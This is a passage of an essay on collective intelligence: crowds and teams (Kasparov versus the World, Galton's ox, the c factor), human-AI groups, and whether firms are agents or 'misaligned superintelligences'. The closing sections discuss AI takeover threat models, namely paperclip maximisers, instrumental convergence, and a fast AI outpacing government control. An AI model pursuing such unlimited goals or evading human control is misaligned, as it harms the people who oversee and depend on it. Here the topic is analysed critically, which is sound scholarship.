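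The cooperation broke down near the end. On move 51 the board's favourite narrowly lost the vote, and some people claimed to have rigged it. Microsoft said this was impossible, so a team member, Martin Sims, showed that he could supply 5% of the votes for a terrible move by himself. On move 54 Krush and the board wanted to push a pawn, while another coach, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move. The voters followed Krush. Later computer analysis showed that her move lost by force and that Bacrot's would have drawn. On move 58 an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation, and a move that the board knew to be hopeless won the vote. Four moves later, 51% voted to resign. The email problem may have mattered even though the position was already lost, because Kasparov did not find the winning route in his own analysis just after the game.

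Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, cites Kasparov's game against the World Team as a classic case of people failing to combine their intelligence. He argues that in most strategy games a team of fairly good players will lose to one very good player, and Kasparov did win. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws the opposite lesson. Nobody on the World Team was as strong as Kasparov and the average voter was far weaker, yet he often couldn't tell who was winning, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game. He had also been reading the team's public discussions. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an earlier internet crowd that didn't coordinate in this way.

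A strong chess player replied to Nielsen that Kasparov had really faced Krush, Khalifman and a lot of followers. He added that allowing a day per move removes much of a champion's advantage, since everyone can look up openings and try moves on a real board. He would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov if they analysed together at that pace. One former voter recalled that by move 18 he had mostly stopped reading the other coaches, because he knew whose move would win the vote. Nielsen answered that many people had made small contributions, which reached the game through Krush.

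Miles and Nielsen can both cite the game because they compare the team with different people. The team lost to the best player in the world but probably played better than any of its members would have alone. Nobody tested how Krush and a few grandmasters would have done without the voters, so the game is weak evidence that thousands of people add anything. Most voters probably helped only by recognising and following good advice. Kasparov also had help from human advisers and a strong chess program, so he wasn't quite a lone individual.

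### Averaging, dividing and choosing

A crowd can beat its members in at least three ways, and the World Team used a bit of each.

The simplest way for a crowd to solve a problem is to average out its members' errors. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid to guess how much an ox would weigh once it had been slaughtered and dressed. Francis Galton analysed 787 legible tickets in *Vox Populi* (1907). The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, so the crowd was less than 1% out. This works because some people guess too high and others too low. If one person guesses 1,150 and another 1,230, they miss by 48 and 32 pounds, but their average misses by only 8. Averaging doesn't reduce a mistake that everyone makes, but when errors are independent and centred on the truth, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so 787 guesses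 reduce it about 28-fold.

Voting does something similar for choices. Suppose 5,001 people choose independently between two moves. If each has a 51% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 8%. A large vote therefore amplifies a slight tendency in either direction. Bad votes also tend to be spread across many moves. On one move, 2.4% of the World Team's votes were for illegal moves, which did no harm because the sensible votes were concentrated on a few good moves.

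People can also divide the work. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each and combining the totals. They can specialise too, as when a rocket company has one person who understands engines and another who understands aerodynamics. Miles points out that specialisation makes a team superhumanly broad but not superhumanly deep, since its engine expert is only as good as a human engine expert. Some work is hard to divide because each step needs the result of the one before. The World Team's analysts could each study a different reply to Kasparov's move, but whoever studied a reply still had to work through it move by move.

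The third way is to collect suggestions and keep the best. This helps with problems that are hard to divide, such as thinking of a strategy. Miles built a simple model in which the quality of each person's idea comes from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Everyone proposes one idea and the team uses the best, so

expected quality = 100 + 20 × *E*ₙ

where *E*ₙ is the expected best of *n* draws, which also determines the gain from choosing among embryos. Two people can expect a best idea of about 111, a hundred people 150, and a thousand people 165. Miles gives lower figures in his video (107, about 125 and 135), which would fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12 better than the 20 he states.

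The returns from adding people diminish quickly with either set of figures. A person working alone would have an idea as good as 165 about once in 1,700 attempts, so the result for the team of a thousand is impressive. But asking all eight billion people on Earth would raise the expected best only to about 228, even if the bell curve still held at such extremes.

Miles thinks even this is too optimistic, for two reasons. One is that people's ideas are correlated. Colleagues who have read the same books tend to miss the same things, so the hundredth suggestion is often much like one of the first ten. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is ρ, the gain over 100 is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

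The other reason is that somebody has to recognise the best idea. The gain is proportional to the accuracy of the judge's ratings, as it is when parents choose embryos with an imperfect genetic score. The table shows each problem separately.

| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Ideas correlated at 0.5, perfect judge | Independent ideas, judge with accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
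| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |

A thousand people with the mediocre judge do barely better than ten people with a perfect one. Something similar happened to the World Team on move 54, when Bacrot had suggested a move that would have saved the game but the voters picked a different one.

Miles's own example is from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly through a move that a human commentator at first took for a mistake. Miles argues that a team of human players would never have made that move, because even if one player had suggested it, the others would have rejected it.

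This objection is strong when judging an idea takes nearly as much skill as having it, but much weaker when checking is easy. Most people can check a completed sudoku, and software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. In these cases, a team can keep a brilliant idea that none of its members could have judged unaided.

The model is also too pessimistic because nobody in it improves anyone else's idea. Miles concludes that a team will never have an idea that no human could think of, but this follows only if each idea comes from one person. Krush began her analysis of move 16 with her own candidates, changed it after Khalifman corrected it, and then worked on it late into the night with her trainer. Scientists improve one another's ideas over generations, and it is hard to believe that a single person starting from nothing could have come up with quantum mechanics.

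### Whether groups have a general intelligence

These methods could make a group good at one thing and poor at another, whereas individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds the single underlying score that best accounts for the results. For individuals this score is called *g*, or general intelligence, and it usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in test results.

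In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, judging a moral problem, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation, and the next factor for only 18%. In a second study of 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%.

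The *c* score also predicted how well the groups in the first study would later play checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average IQ, at 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) found that the eye test predicted *c* equally well in groups that communicated only by text, so it probably measures something broader than reading faces.

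The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. Even if the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would account for at least 20%, because each task makes up a fifth of the total. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.28, and if every pair had exactly that correlation, the first factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%. A stricter calculation that counts only what the tasks share gives 31% for the first study and 35% for the second.

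The factor also fits some tasks much better than others. In the first study it accounted for about three quarters of the variation in visual puzzles but only about a seventh in brainstorming. Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, and their main criticism was that the general factor explains little of the variation on many group tasks. They also suspected that some groups weren't trying. Such groups do badly at everything, which makes the tasks look related even if no general ability exists.

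Woolley, Kim and Malone replied to this criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), later combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. The way members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill. Woolley and Malone also co-wrote this paper, so it was not independent confirmation.

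Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the collective intelligence factor, *c*, had succeeded, while every attempt by unconnected researchers had partly or completely failed. On average, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. In the few studies that also measured members' IQ, average IQ predicted almost nothing, as Woolley had found. But earlier and broader reviews had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28, which suggests that an ordinary IQ test may predict a team's results about as well as *c* does. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking or reading emotions, though groups with more conscientious members did somewhat better.

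The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Across 21 experiments, groups showed a general ability on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones. This would be a serious limitation, since few of the problems people bring to a committee have clear instructions and a right answer.

Even if *c* is real, it measures differences between groups, much as IQ measures differences between people. It doesn't show that a group is more intelligent than its members. A group could have the highest *c* score in the study and still do worse on every task than its cleverest member would have done alone. The results also don't extend easily to crowds, because the groups had at most five or six members, who could all talk to each other.

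The factor *c* would show that some of a group's ability depends on how its members work together. This bears on the argument that a company's intelligence is natural because all the thinking happens inside its employees. The World Team supports the same point without factor analysis, since the analysis tree made the same people play better. Part of the team's skill seems to have been in its organisation, in the sense that deleting the tree and the bulletin board would have destroyed that part without harming any of the players.

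Whether such a crowd is an intelligence of its own depends on how general an intelligence must be. Galton's crowd could estimate the weight of an ox, but its members never met, and Galton combined their guesses himself. The World Team showed its ability only in chess. Woolley's groups come closest to meeting Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success across many environments, and they were artificial in the sense that researchers formed them by random assignment. A definition wide enough to include them as artificial intelligences would also include juries and most pub quiz teams.

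### Groups with AI members

The World Team's members ran chess programs and consulted computer-generated endgame tables, and Marko and Haworth described the team as "an unprecedented carbon and silicon intelligence". But the programs only gave advice, and people chose the moves. A free program on an ordinary phone would now beat both Kasparov and the World Team, and it would play worse if 58,000 people could outvote it.

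Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, were more hopeful about mixed groups because they thought people and AI had complementary strengths. Some of the human strengths they listed, such as understanding context and nuance in language, no longer distinguish people from AI. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This looks like Miles's problem of recognition again, since a person who knows less than the AI can't easily tell when to overrule it.

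Experiments from 2025 gave more encouraging results for creative work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but AI largely removed this difference. It provided the breadth that teams usually get by combining specialists. A second person still helped, because pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas.

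Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had more than 2,000 people make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those working with AI produced more per person and wrote better text, while the human pairs made better images. The two sets of advertisements performed about equally well when run online. Working with AI therefore clearly raised output, but may not have improved the finished advertisements.

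Adding AI members to a group may help less than adding people, because AI models make such similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A group that replaced its people with copies of one model would be much faster but would lose most of the variety that made Galton's crowd accurate.

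## Whether a firm is an intelligent agent

A company is a better candidate than a crowd for being an intelligence in its own right, because its employees share a budget, a chain of command and a plan for next year. The visitors who guessed the weight of Galton's ox, by contrast, had little in common except the competition. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that large companies are already intelligent agents, and that few people have noticed.

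### Kuipers's argument

Kuipers took his definition of an agent from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The chapter defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. For example, a person perceives with eyes and acts with hands, a robot perceives with cameras and acts with motors, and a program perceives by receiving keystrokes and acts by writing files.

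Sales figures and customer complaints would presumably count as a company's sensors, though Kuipers didn't list any. A company acts by signing contracts, buying property and suing people. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos, but Kuipers thought most of it was in the minds and skills of the staff, including their sense of how people do things there. He described two kinds of inference. In one, the company follows set procedures, as when a bank checks a loan application. In the other, one person reaches a decision, and colleagues compare it with the company's goals and priorities before anyone acts on it.

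Kuipers argued that a large company is distinct from the people who run it, citing Apple's dismissal of its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. If Apple and Jobs had been the same agent, he reasoned, Apple could not have fired him. He thought this could be true even if the event was also a power struggle among managers. Signals in a brain also compete until one wins, and we still say that the person made the decision. He accepted that a tiny company is effectively the same agent as its founder, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

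The example shows less than he wanted. Apple's board sided with the chief executive, John Sculley, who stripped Jobs of his duties, and Jobs resigned a few months later. So Apple wasn't Jobs, but "Apple" could still have been a name for Sculley and the board. If four friends stop inviting a fifth to dinner, they don't become a new agent. A better example would be a company doing something nobody could predict from what each member thinks the company should do.

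Kuipers was one of the few writers to call companies AIs directly, at one point referring to them as "these AIs". He denied that they are persons, though, and suggested replacing "legal person" with "legal agent". He thought it unlikely that a company is conscious. Since it can't feel shame or guilt, it has no conscience, and it also can't imagine something that doesn't exist yet. Steve Jobs could picture a product and insist on getting it, whereas committees are notoriously bad at design.

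Kuipers counted what employees know as the company's knowledge, so he should probably have counted what Steve Jobs imagined as Apple's imagination. If employees' knowledge and imagination don't belong to the company, it loses most of its intelligence. Consciousness is different, because a company doesn't obviously have experiences of its own just because its employees do.

Kuipers worried more about companies than about robots, because competition selects companies that are good at surviving and accumulating wealth. He was not using companies to warn people about AI. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small and called the "Terminator" scenario implausible, though he did not argue the point at length. One can accept his argument that firms are agents and reject his estimate of the risk from robots, because neither depends on the other.

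A more basic worry is that the definition of an agent is too loose. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches on the heating, and Poole and Mackworth put it on the same list of agents as companies. Russell and Norvig wrote that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They reserved AI for artefacts that have significant computational resources and face nontrivial decisions.

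Kuipers can therefore answer that a thermostat is only an agent, while a company is an intelligent one because it solves difficult problems. That seems right, but the argument then depends on the company's problem-solving and very little on the definition of an agent. A sceptic will say that the employees do all the problem-solving.

### How a group can reach a conclusion its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a stronger argument in their book *Group Agency* (2011). It starts from a puzzle about courts that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986. *Paradoxes*, an introduction to the theory of combining judgments, sets out the puzzle. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

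| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. If the judges vote on the verdict, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on the two premises, each passes two to one, and the law then requires them to find the defendant liable.

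The contradiction can arise without an unusual set of opinions. If each judge had an independent 50% chance of accepting each premise, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of cases. As the number of judges grew, the proportion would approach 25%. Real judges don't decide at random, so these figures don't show how often the contradiction arises in practice.

The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the verdict, but then it finds the defendant not liable and can't give reasons, because a majority accepts each of the grounds for liability. Or it can vote only on the grounds and accept what follows, which gives it reasons for a verdict that two of the three judges think is wrong.

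A group that votes separately on three premises can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose a company will launch a product only if it is safe, people will buy it, and the factory can make it on time. One director doubts the safety, another the demand, and the third the factory. Each premise passes by two to one, so the company launches the product even though all three directors think it should not.

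Switching from majority voting to another simple rule doesn't solve the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit considered procedures that accept any mix of consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. They proved that no such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers when the questions are connected like those before the court.

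A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up, usually the rule that its answer to each question depends only on what members think about that question. The members' opinions, taken together, still determine the group's opinions as a whole. Philosophers say that the group's opinions *supervene* on the members'. But one can't work out the group's view on a question just by asking its members about that question. List and Pettit say that such a group has to develop a mind of its own.

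Majority votes taken at different times can also conflict. A board might vote in January against new borrowing and in March for a new factory, then find in June that it can afford the factory only by cutting research, which a majority opposes. If the board keeps to its earlier decisions, it has to overrule the current majority.

In this case, unlike in the story about Apple, someone who had asked each director whether to launch the product would have wrongly predicted that the company would not launch it.

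### List's parallel between group agents and AI

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compared groups such as firms with AI systems. He required an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there. Similarly, a company that aims to sell more and whose research shows rising demand builds a factory.

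List argued that companies really have goals by appealing to how social scientists explain their behaviour. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a strategic game. He argued that if we can't make sense of something's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them, just as we believe in gravity because physics can't do without it. He didn't count the pedestrians on a street, or even workers on strike, as a group agent, because the agents there are still the individuals. The argument would also exclude the thermostat, because a short description of its switch explains everything it does.

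List concluded that agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware (biological, electronic and social) and that one can view group agents as special cases of AI systems. But he had defined AI as artificial systems with certain cognitive capacities or autonomy, and mentioned computers and robots only as examples, so he assumed something close to the wide definition without arguing for it. Someone who prefers the narrow definition can accept the rest of his comparison and say that companies and AI systems are two kinds of artificial agent.

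List was more interested in the moral similarities between firms and AI systems. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls this a *responsibility gap* and expects similar gaps when an autonomous AI system causes harm even though its developers and operators took reasonable care.

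One could close the gap by holding the company or the AI system itself responsible, but only if it is fit to be held responsible, as a hurricane is not. List proposed that the entity must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have access to the information it needs, and control its choices. He thought that well-run companies can meet these conditions through bodies such as ethics committees, and that AI systems could in principle. In his view, regulators should allow powerful companies to operate only if they meet the conditions. For AI systems in high-stakes settings, he would also accept an arrangement that transfers full responsibility to legal representatives. None of this would excuse the people who designed, authorised or carried out a harmful action.

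The comparison between organisations and software is weaker here than List suggests. An ethics committee can respond to moral reasons because its members can. List replied to this objection that how an organisation achieves the ability doesn't matter. That may be true when we are deciding whether to blame a company, but the success of ethics committees is very little evidence about whether software with no people inside it could respond to moral reasons too.

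List distinguished *derivative* rights, which we grant because they are useful to others, from *non-derivative* rights, which an entity has because it matters in itself. A university has a derivative right to own buildings and employ staff because it needs both to teach, and an AI system might one day have similar rights if that served people's interests. Non-derivative rights require at least the potential for conscious experience. List thought that neither companies nor the AI systems of 2021 had this potential, because they lacked the dense internal feedback of a mammal's cortex. He considered it unlikely that a company could ever be organised that way, but did not rule it out for future computers. If he is right, companies will be a poor guide to the moral status of AI, even if they teach us a lot about liability.

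### Whether group agents are a fiction

Lawyers have long treated companies as persons, but one objection to counting firms as agents is that this is only a legal convenience. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the river doesn't make decisions. Being able to own property and go to court is therefore no evidence of agency, although Kuipers built both into his definition of a corporate entity. However, List and Pettit's argument doesn't depend on legal status, because a criminal gang with no legal existence could face the discursive dilemma and resolve it as a court does.

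A broader version of the objection is that all talk of what companies want is a manner of speaking, like saying that the markets are nervous. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, raises this challenge against List and Pettit. Pettit had replied to several forms of it in a 2014 paper, *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*: that the talk is a metaphor, that it is really about one or more individuals whose agency we credit to the group, and that it adds nothing to our explanations. The discursive dilemma helps answer all three. A well-run board notices when its commitments conflict and revises them, which a nervous market doesn't do. Some companies simply carry out their owner's wishes, but no individual has the views of the company that launched the product. Since those views don't follow from what the directors think about the launch, attributing them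 to the company seems to explain something.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen disputes the last of these points. He accepts that it may be right to hold groups responsible, but denies that treating them as agents helps us predict what they do. His reason is that List and Pettit neglect how members vote strategically. Suppose the court votes on the premises. Judge 2 believes that the contract forbade the action, but that the defendant didn't do it and should win. Judge 2 can vote dishonestly on the contract to defeat that premise and get the verdict that most of the judges wanted. Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that if members care only about the outcome, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion lead to the same judgments in equilibrium. We could then predict the verdict from what the judges want, without mentioning the court's own views.

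This is a serious objection, but strategic voting does not remove the gap between the court and its members. After Judge 2's dishonest vote, the court officially holds that the contract did not forbid the action, although two of the three judges believe it did. The court now differs from its members in its reasons rather than its verdict, and later courts may follow those reasons as precedent. Many group members also care about more than the outcome or have to defend their votes in public, which may discourage strategic voting. Group agency therefore probably explains more about some groups than others, and least about those whose members know each other's views and feel free to misreport their own.

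Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, denies that group agents exist. Spiegel draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that early humans evolved the ability to pursue a shared goal with a partner, and later to follow the norms of a large group of strangers. People hunting an antelope together share a goal, and each knows their own role and their partner's, unlike people who happen to run to the same shelter in a storm. Spiegel argues that only individuals exist in either case, and that what we call a group is a number of individuals who have synchronised their intentions, starting with the intention to belong.

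Spiegel argues that the discursive dilemma does not create a group mind. When majority votes conflict, we could conclude that the individuals have failed to form a group in the strict sense, or adjust the rules until most members can accept the result. Talking about companies may be simpler than talking about thousands of employees, but Spiegel considers this only a convenience. Spiegel compares it to thermodynamics, which describes a gas in a few numbers although physicists can derive its laws from the statistics of particles.

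The comparison with temperature seems to favour List and Pettit, because physicists who learned that temperature comes from the motion of particles did not conclude that gases have no temperature. List and Pettit agree with Spiegel that members' attitudes and actions determine everything a group does, so part of the disagreement is about what it takes for something to exist. Spiegel's account also fits awkwardly with groups that outlast their members. A company can owe a pension that it promised in 1980, before any of its current managers joined. It is simpler to say that the company made the promise than that each new manager synchronises with it.

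Spiegel is more persuasive about punishment. The American consumer regulator fined Facebook about $5 billion over privacy violations linked to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Such a fine can hurt employees who knew nothing about the violations and lose their jobs, while the people who made the decisions go unpunished. Spiegel would rather give named individuals specific duties and penalise those who neglect them. That may well work better, but it is a reason to change how we punish companies, and someone who believes in group agents could support it too.

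### Agents made of people

I think the examples of the court and the board make List and Pettit's view plausible. If they are right, a well-organised company is an agent made by people. It still may not be an artificial intelligence, because its employees may be doing the thinking.

In a footnote, List mentions the relevant difference, which is that people typically *cause* an AI system to exist but *constitute* a group agent. A language model would still answer questions if all the engineers who built it retired. If everyone left a traditional company, its contracts and procedures would remain, but nothing would be left to use them.

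Like the World Team's analysis tree, a company's procedures contribute something, since the same three directors would have reached the opposite decision if they had voted on the launch directly. But the contribution is small. The procedure only requires counting votes and drawing an obvious conclusion, while the directors did the difficult work of assessing safety, demand and the factory.

How much of a group's intelligence comes from its members, and how much from the way they are arranged, can vary. List discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block in which each member of a huge population imitates a single neuron, and their messages to one another reproduce the workings of a brain. The participants would not need to understand what the whole was doing, so any intelligence it had would belong to the arrangement and not to them. That would be a good case for calling a group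 of people an artificial intelligence. A call centre whose staff must read from a script is slightly similar, because whoever wrote the script has done much of the thinking in advance. A law firm is close to the opposite extreme, since its clients pay for the lawyers' own judgment.

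## Whether a firm is a misaligned superintelligence

Even if a company's employees do most of its thinking, the company might be more capable than any of them and pursue something that few of them want. Several writers therefore argue that large firms are already what AI safety researchers fear, a *misaligned superintelligence*, meaning an agent that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. Robert Miles has noticed that people draw opposite conclusions from this comparison. Some conclude that society should control companies much more tightly. Others reply that companies have made people far richer, so a misaligned superintelligence can't be so bad. Both conclusions assume that firms are far more capable than people and that their goals conflict with people's, but either claim could be true without the other.

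### Companies as "slow AI"

The best-known version comes from *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a congress of hackers by the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2017). He said that artificial intelligence appeared between 1553 and 1844, by which he meant "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". In 1844 the British Parliament created a register on which people could set up a company for a fee. Stross didn't explain the earlier date, but in 1553 the merchants behind the Muscovy Company, one of the first English companies with shareholders, sent out their first ships.

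Stross compared companies to a *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined AI that pursues one trivial goal without limit and destroys everything else in doing so. It would kill people without malice, because it could make their atoms into paperclips. AI safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to behave alike in some ways, because money, power and continued existence help with almost any goal. They call this *instrumental convergence*. Stross applied the idea to firms, and thought that money was as vital to them as breathing is to mammals. A brewery and an insurance company have different official goals, but both need revenue, and a firm that doesn't earn any goes bankrupt or is absorbed by a bigger one.

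However, a firm can need revenue without trying to maximise it, just as mammals need air but don't try to breathe as much as possible. A family bakery, for example, can last for generations without trying to grow. The pressure to earn as much as possible comes mainly from shareholders who can replace the managers or sell to someone who will, so it is strong in some firms and weak in others. Stross also accepted that real companies have several aims, including those of whoever is in charge, whereas a paperclip maximiser has only one.

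Stross thought the resemblance was closer for whole industries. Car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together sustain a system in which about 1.25 million people die in road accidents each year, although none of these businesses wants anyone to die. He credited regulation with making cars much safer since the 1930s, but thought it often failed because regulators may come from the industry they regulate or act too late.

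Another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang, used the comparison to cast doubt on the danger from AI in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He had found it odd that the AI in Elon Musk's example, which picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields, could be clever enough to do this but never consider whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that companies behave the same way. Their managers can presumably reflect on what they are doing, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He concluded that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism". He thought the fear was probably sincere but did not reflect a real threat, and he worried more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

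The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), agreeing that companies and future AI systems have something important in common. In his example, everyone at Facebook knows that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He denied that the likeness makes AI any safer, since stars resemble fusion power plants and nobody concludes that fusion power will never exist. He also noted that the worry about AI began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and that technology billionaires took it up later, so it is unlikely to be just a projection of how billionaires behave.

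Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was really writing about capitalism. Most of the essay is about capitalism, but Chiang did make one argument about AI itself. He said superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could equally well imagine a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. A reader replied that if he cared only about proving theorems and had enough power, he would turn Chiang's atoms into more brain to prove them with. This is instrumental convergence again, and Chiang doesn't address it. His point about reflection has a similar problem. An AI that stopped to ask whether strawberry fields were a good idea would have to judge them by some standard, and if it cared only about strawberries, it would carry on.

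### How far firms exceed human ability

The researcher Sebastian Benthall and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, had earlier disagreed about whether organisations are already more intelligent than people. Benthall described the exchange in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. Muehlhauser counted an agent as superhuman only if it was at least as good as humans at just about every skill. An organisation may be better than most people at digging oil wells, but few organisations are the best at composing music or proving theorems. The brains of an organisation's members also have to fit inside their skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

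Benthall answered that the test should count only the skills that matter to an entity's goals, and an oil company doesn't need to compose. This makes the test too easy, because a pocket calculator would then be superintelligent. But Muehlhauser's examples aren't decisive either, since an oil company that wanted a symphony could hire a composer. The stronger objection is that the symphony would be only as good as that composer could make it. Companies are about as versatile as people, and on many tasks no better than the best person they can hire.

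Benthall also pointed out that organisations can buy warehouses of computers and pay for AI research, so the size of a human skull doesn't limit them. He concluded that many already work hard to improve their own intelligence. That is a fair reply, but if it is the computers that exceed human ability, the company has become superintelligent by acquiring an AI in the ordinary sense. To find out what organisation alone can achieve, one has to imagine companies without AI, as Miles does.

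Yudkowsky made the most detailed comparison of this kind, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He agreed that companies are far better than individuals at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. But he thought that if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it probably wouldn't have played much better than its strongest player, and so it would have lost to the world champion, as the World Team lost to Kasparov. According to the introductory website AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed largely by himself. That can't be tested, but it is hard to think of a committee that has done anything similar.

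Companies have no advantage in speed over the people in them either. Adding staff helps only with the parts of a job that people can do at the same time. If a fraction *s* of the job consists of steps that have to follow one another, and *n* people share the rest equally, then compared with one person they can work faster by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, also limits how much a firm can speed up a job by adding people. If a tenth of the job has to happen in sequence, ten people finish about five times as fast as one person, a thousand people finish 9.9 times as fast, and no number of people can finish more than ten times as fast. The real gains would be smaller, because these figures leave out time spent in meetings. Software that performed every step a thousand times as fast, including the sequential ones, would finish the whole job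 a thousand times as fast.

Miles makes a related distinction between *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, and *latency*, the time it takes to complete a single piece of work. He compares a company to a hard disk sent by post. A terabyte disk that arrives in two days carries as much data as an old dial-up modem could send in about four and a half years. But the modem would deliver the first page of text in under a second, while the disk would deliver nothing for two days. Large companies also do huge amounts of work but react slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can sometimes control them, and he expects that a superintelligent AI could have both high throughput and low latency.

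But governments are slow too. Stross mentions that the European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until 2017, eight years after the company's founding, by which time it had spread around the world. So companies' slowness gives governments time to respond but doesn't ensure that they use it. An AI that planned and acted in minutes might not leave them enough time.

Companies also do little to improve their own intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that this is partly because they consist almost entirely of people, whose brains they can't redesign, and that when they try to improve how they think, they often just add bureaucracy. In the discussion of *The UFAI among us*, an older forum post that called companies AIs with people as parts ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), one participant objected that companies do change how they work, and even how they go about changing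 it. A modern company sent back to the 1950s, with only that decade's technology, would probably outmanoeuvre its competitors quickly. When Ford introduced the moving assembly line, for example, the time to assemble a car fell from about twelve hours to about an hour and a half. But the line didn't make Ford's engineers any better at inventing the next improvement, and other manufacturers soon copied it. Companies therefore improve over decades and mostly together, which makes it hard for any one of them to get far ahead of the rest.

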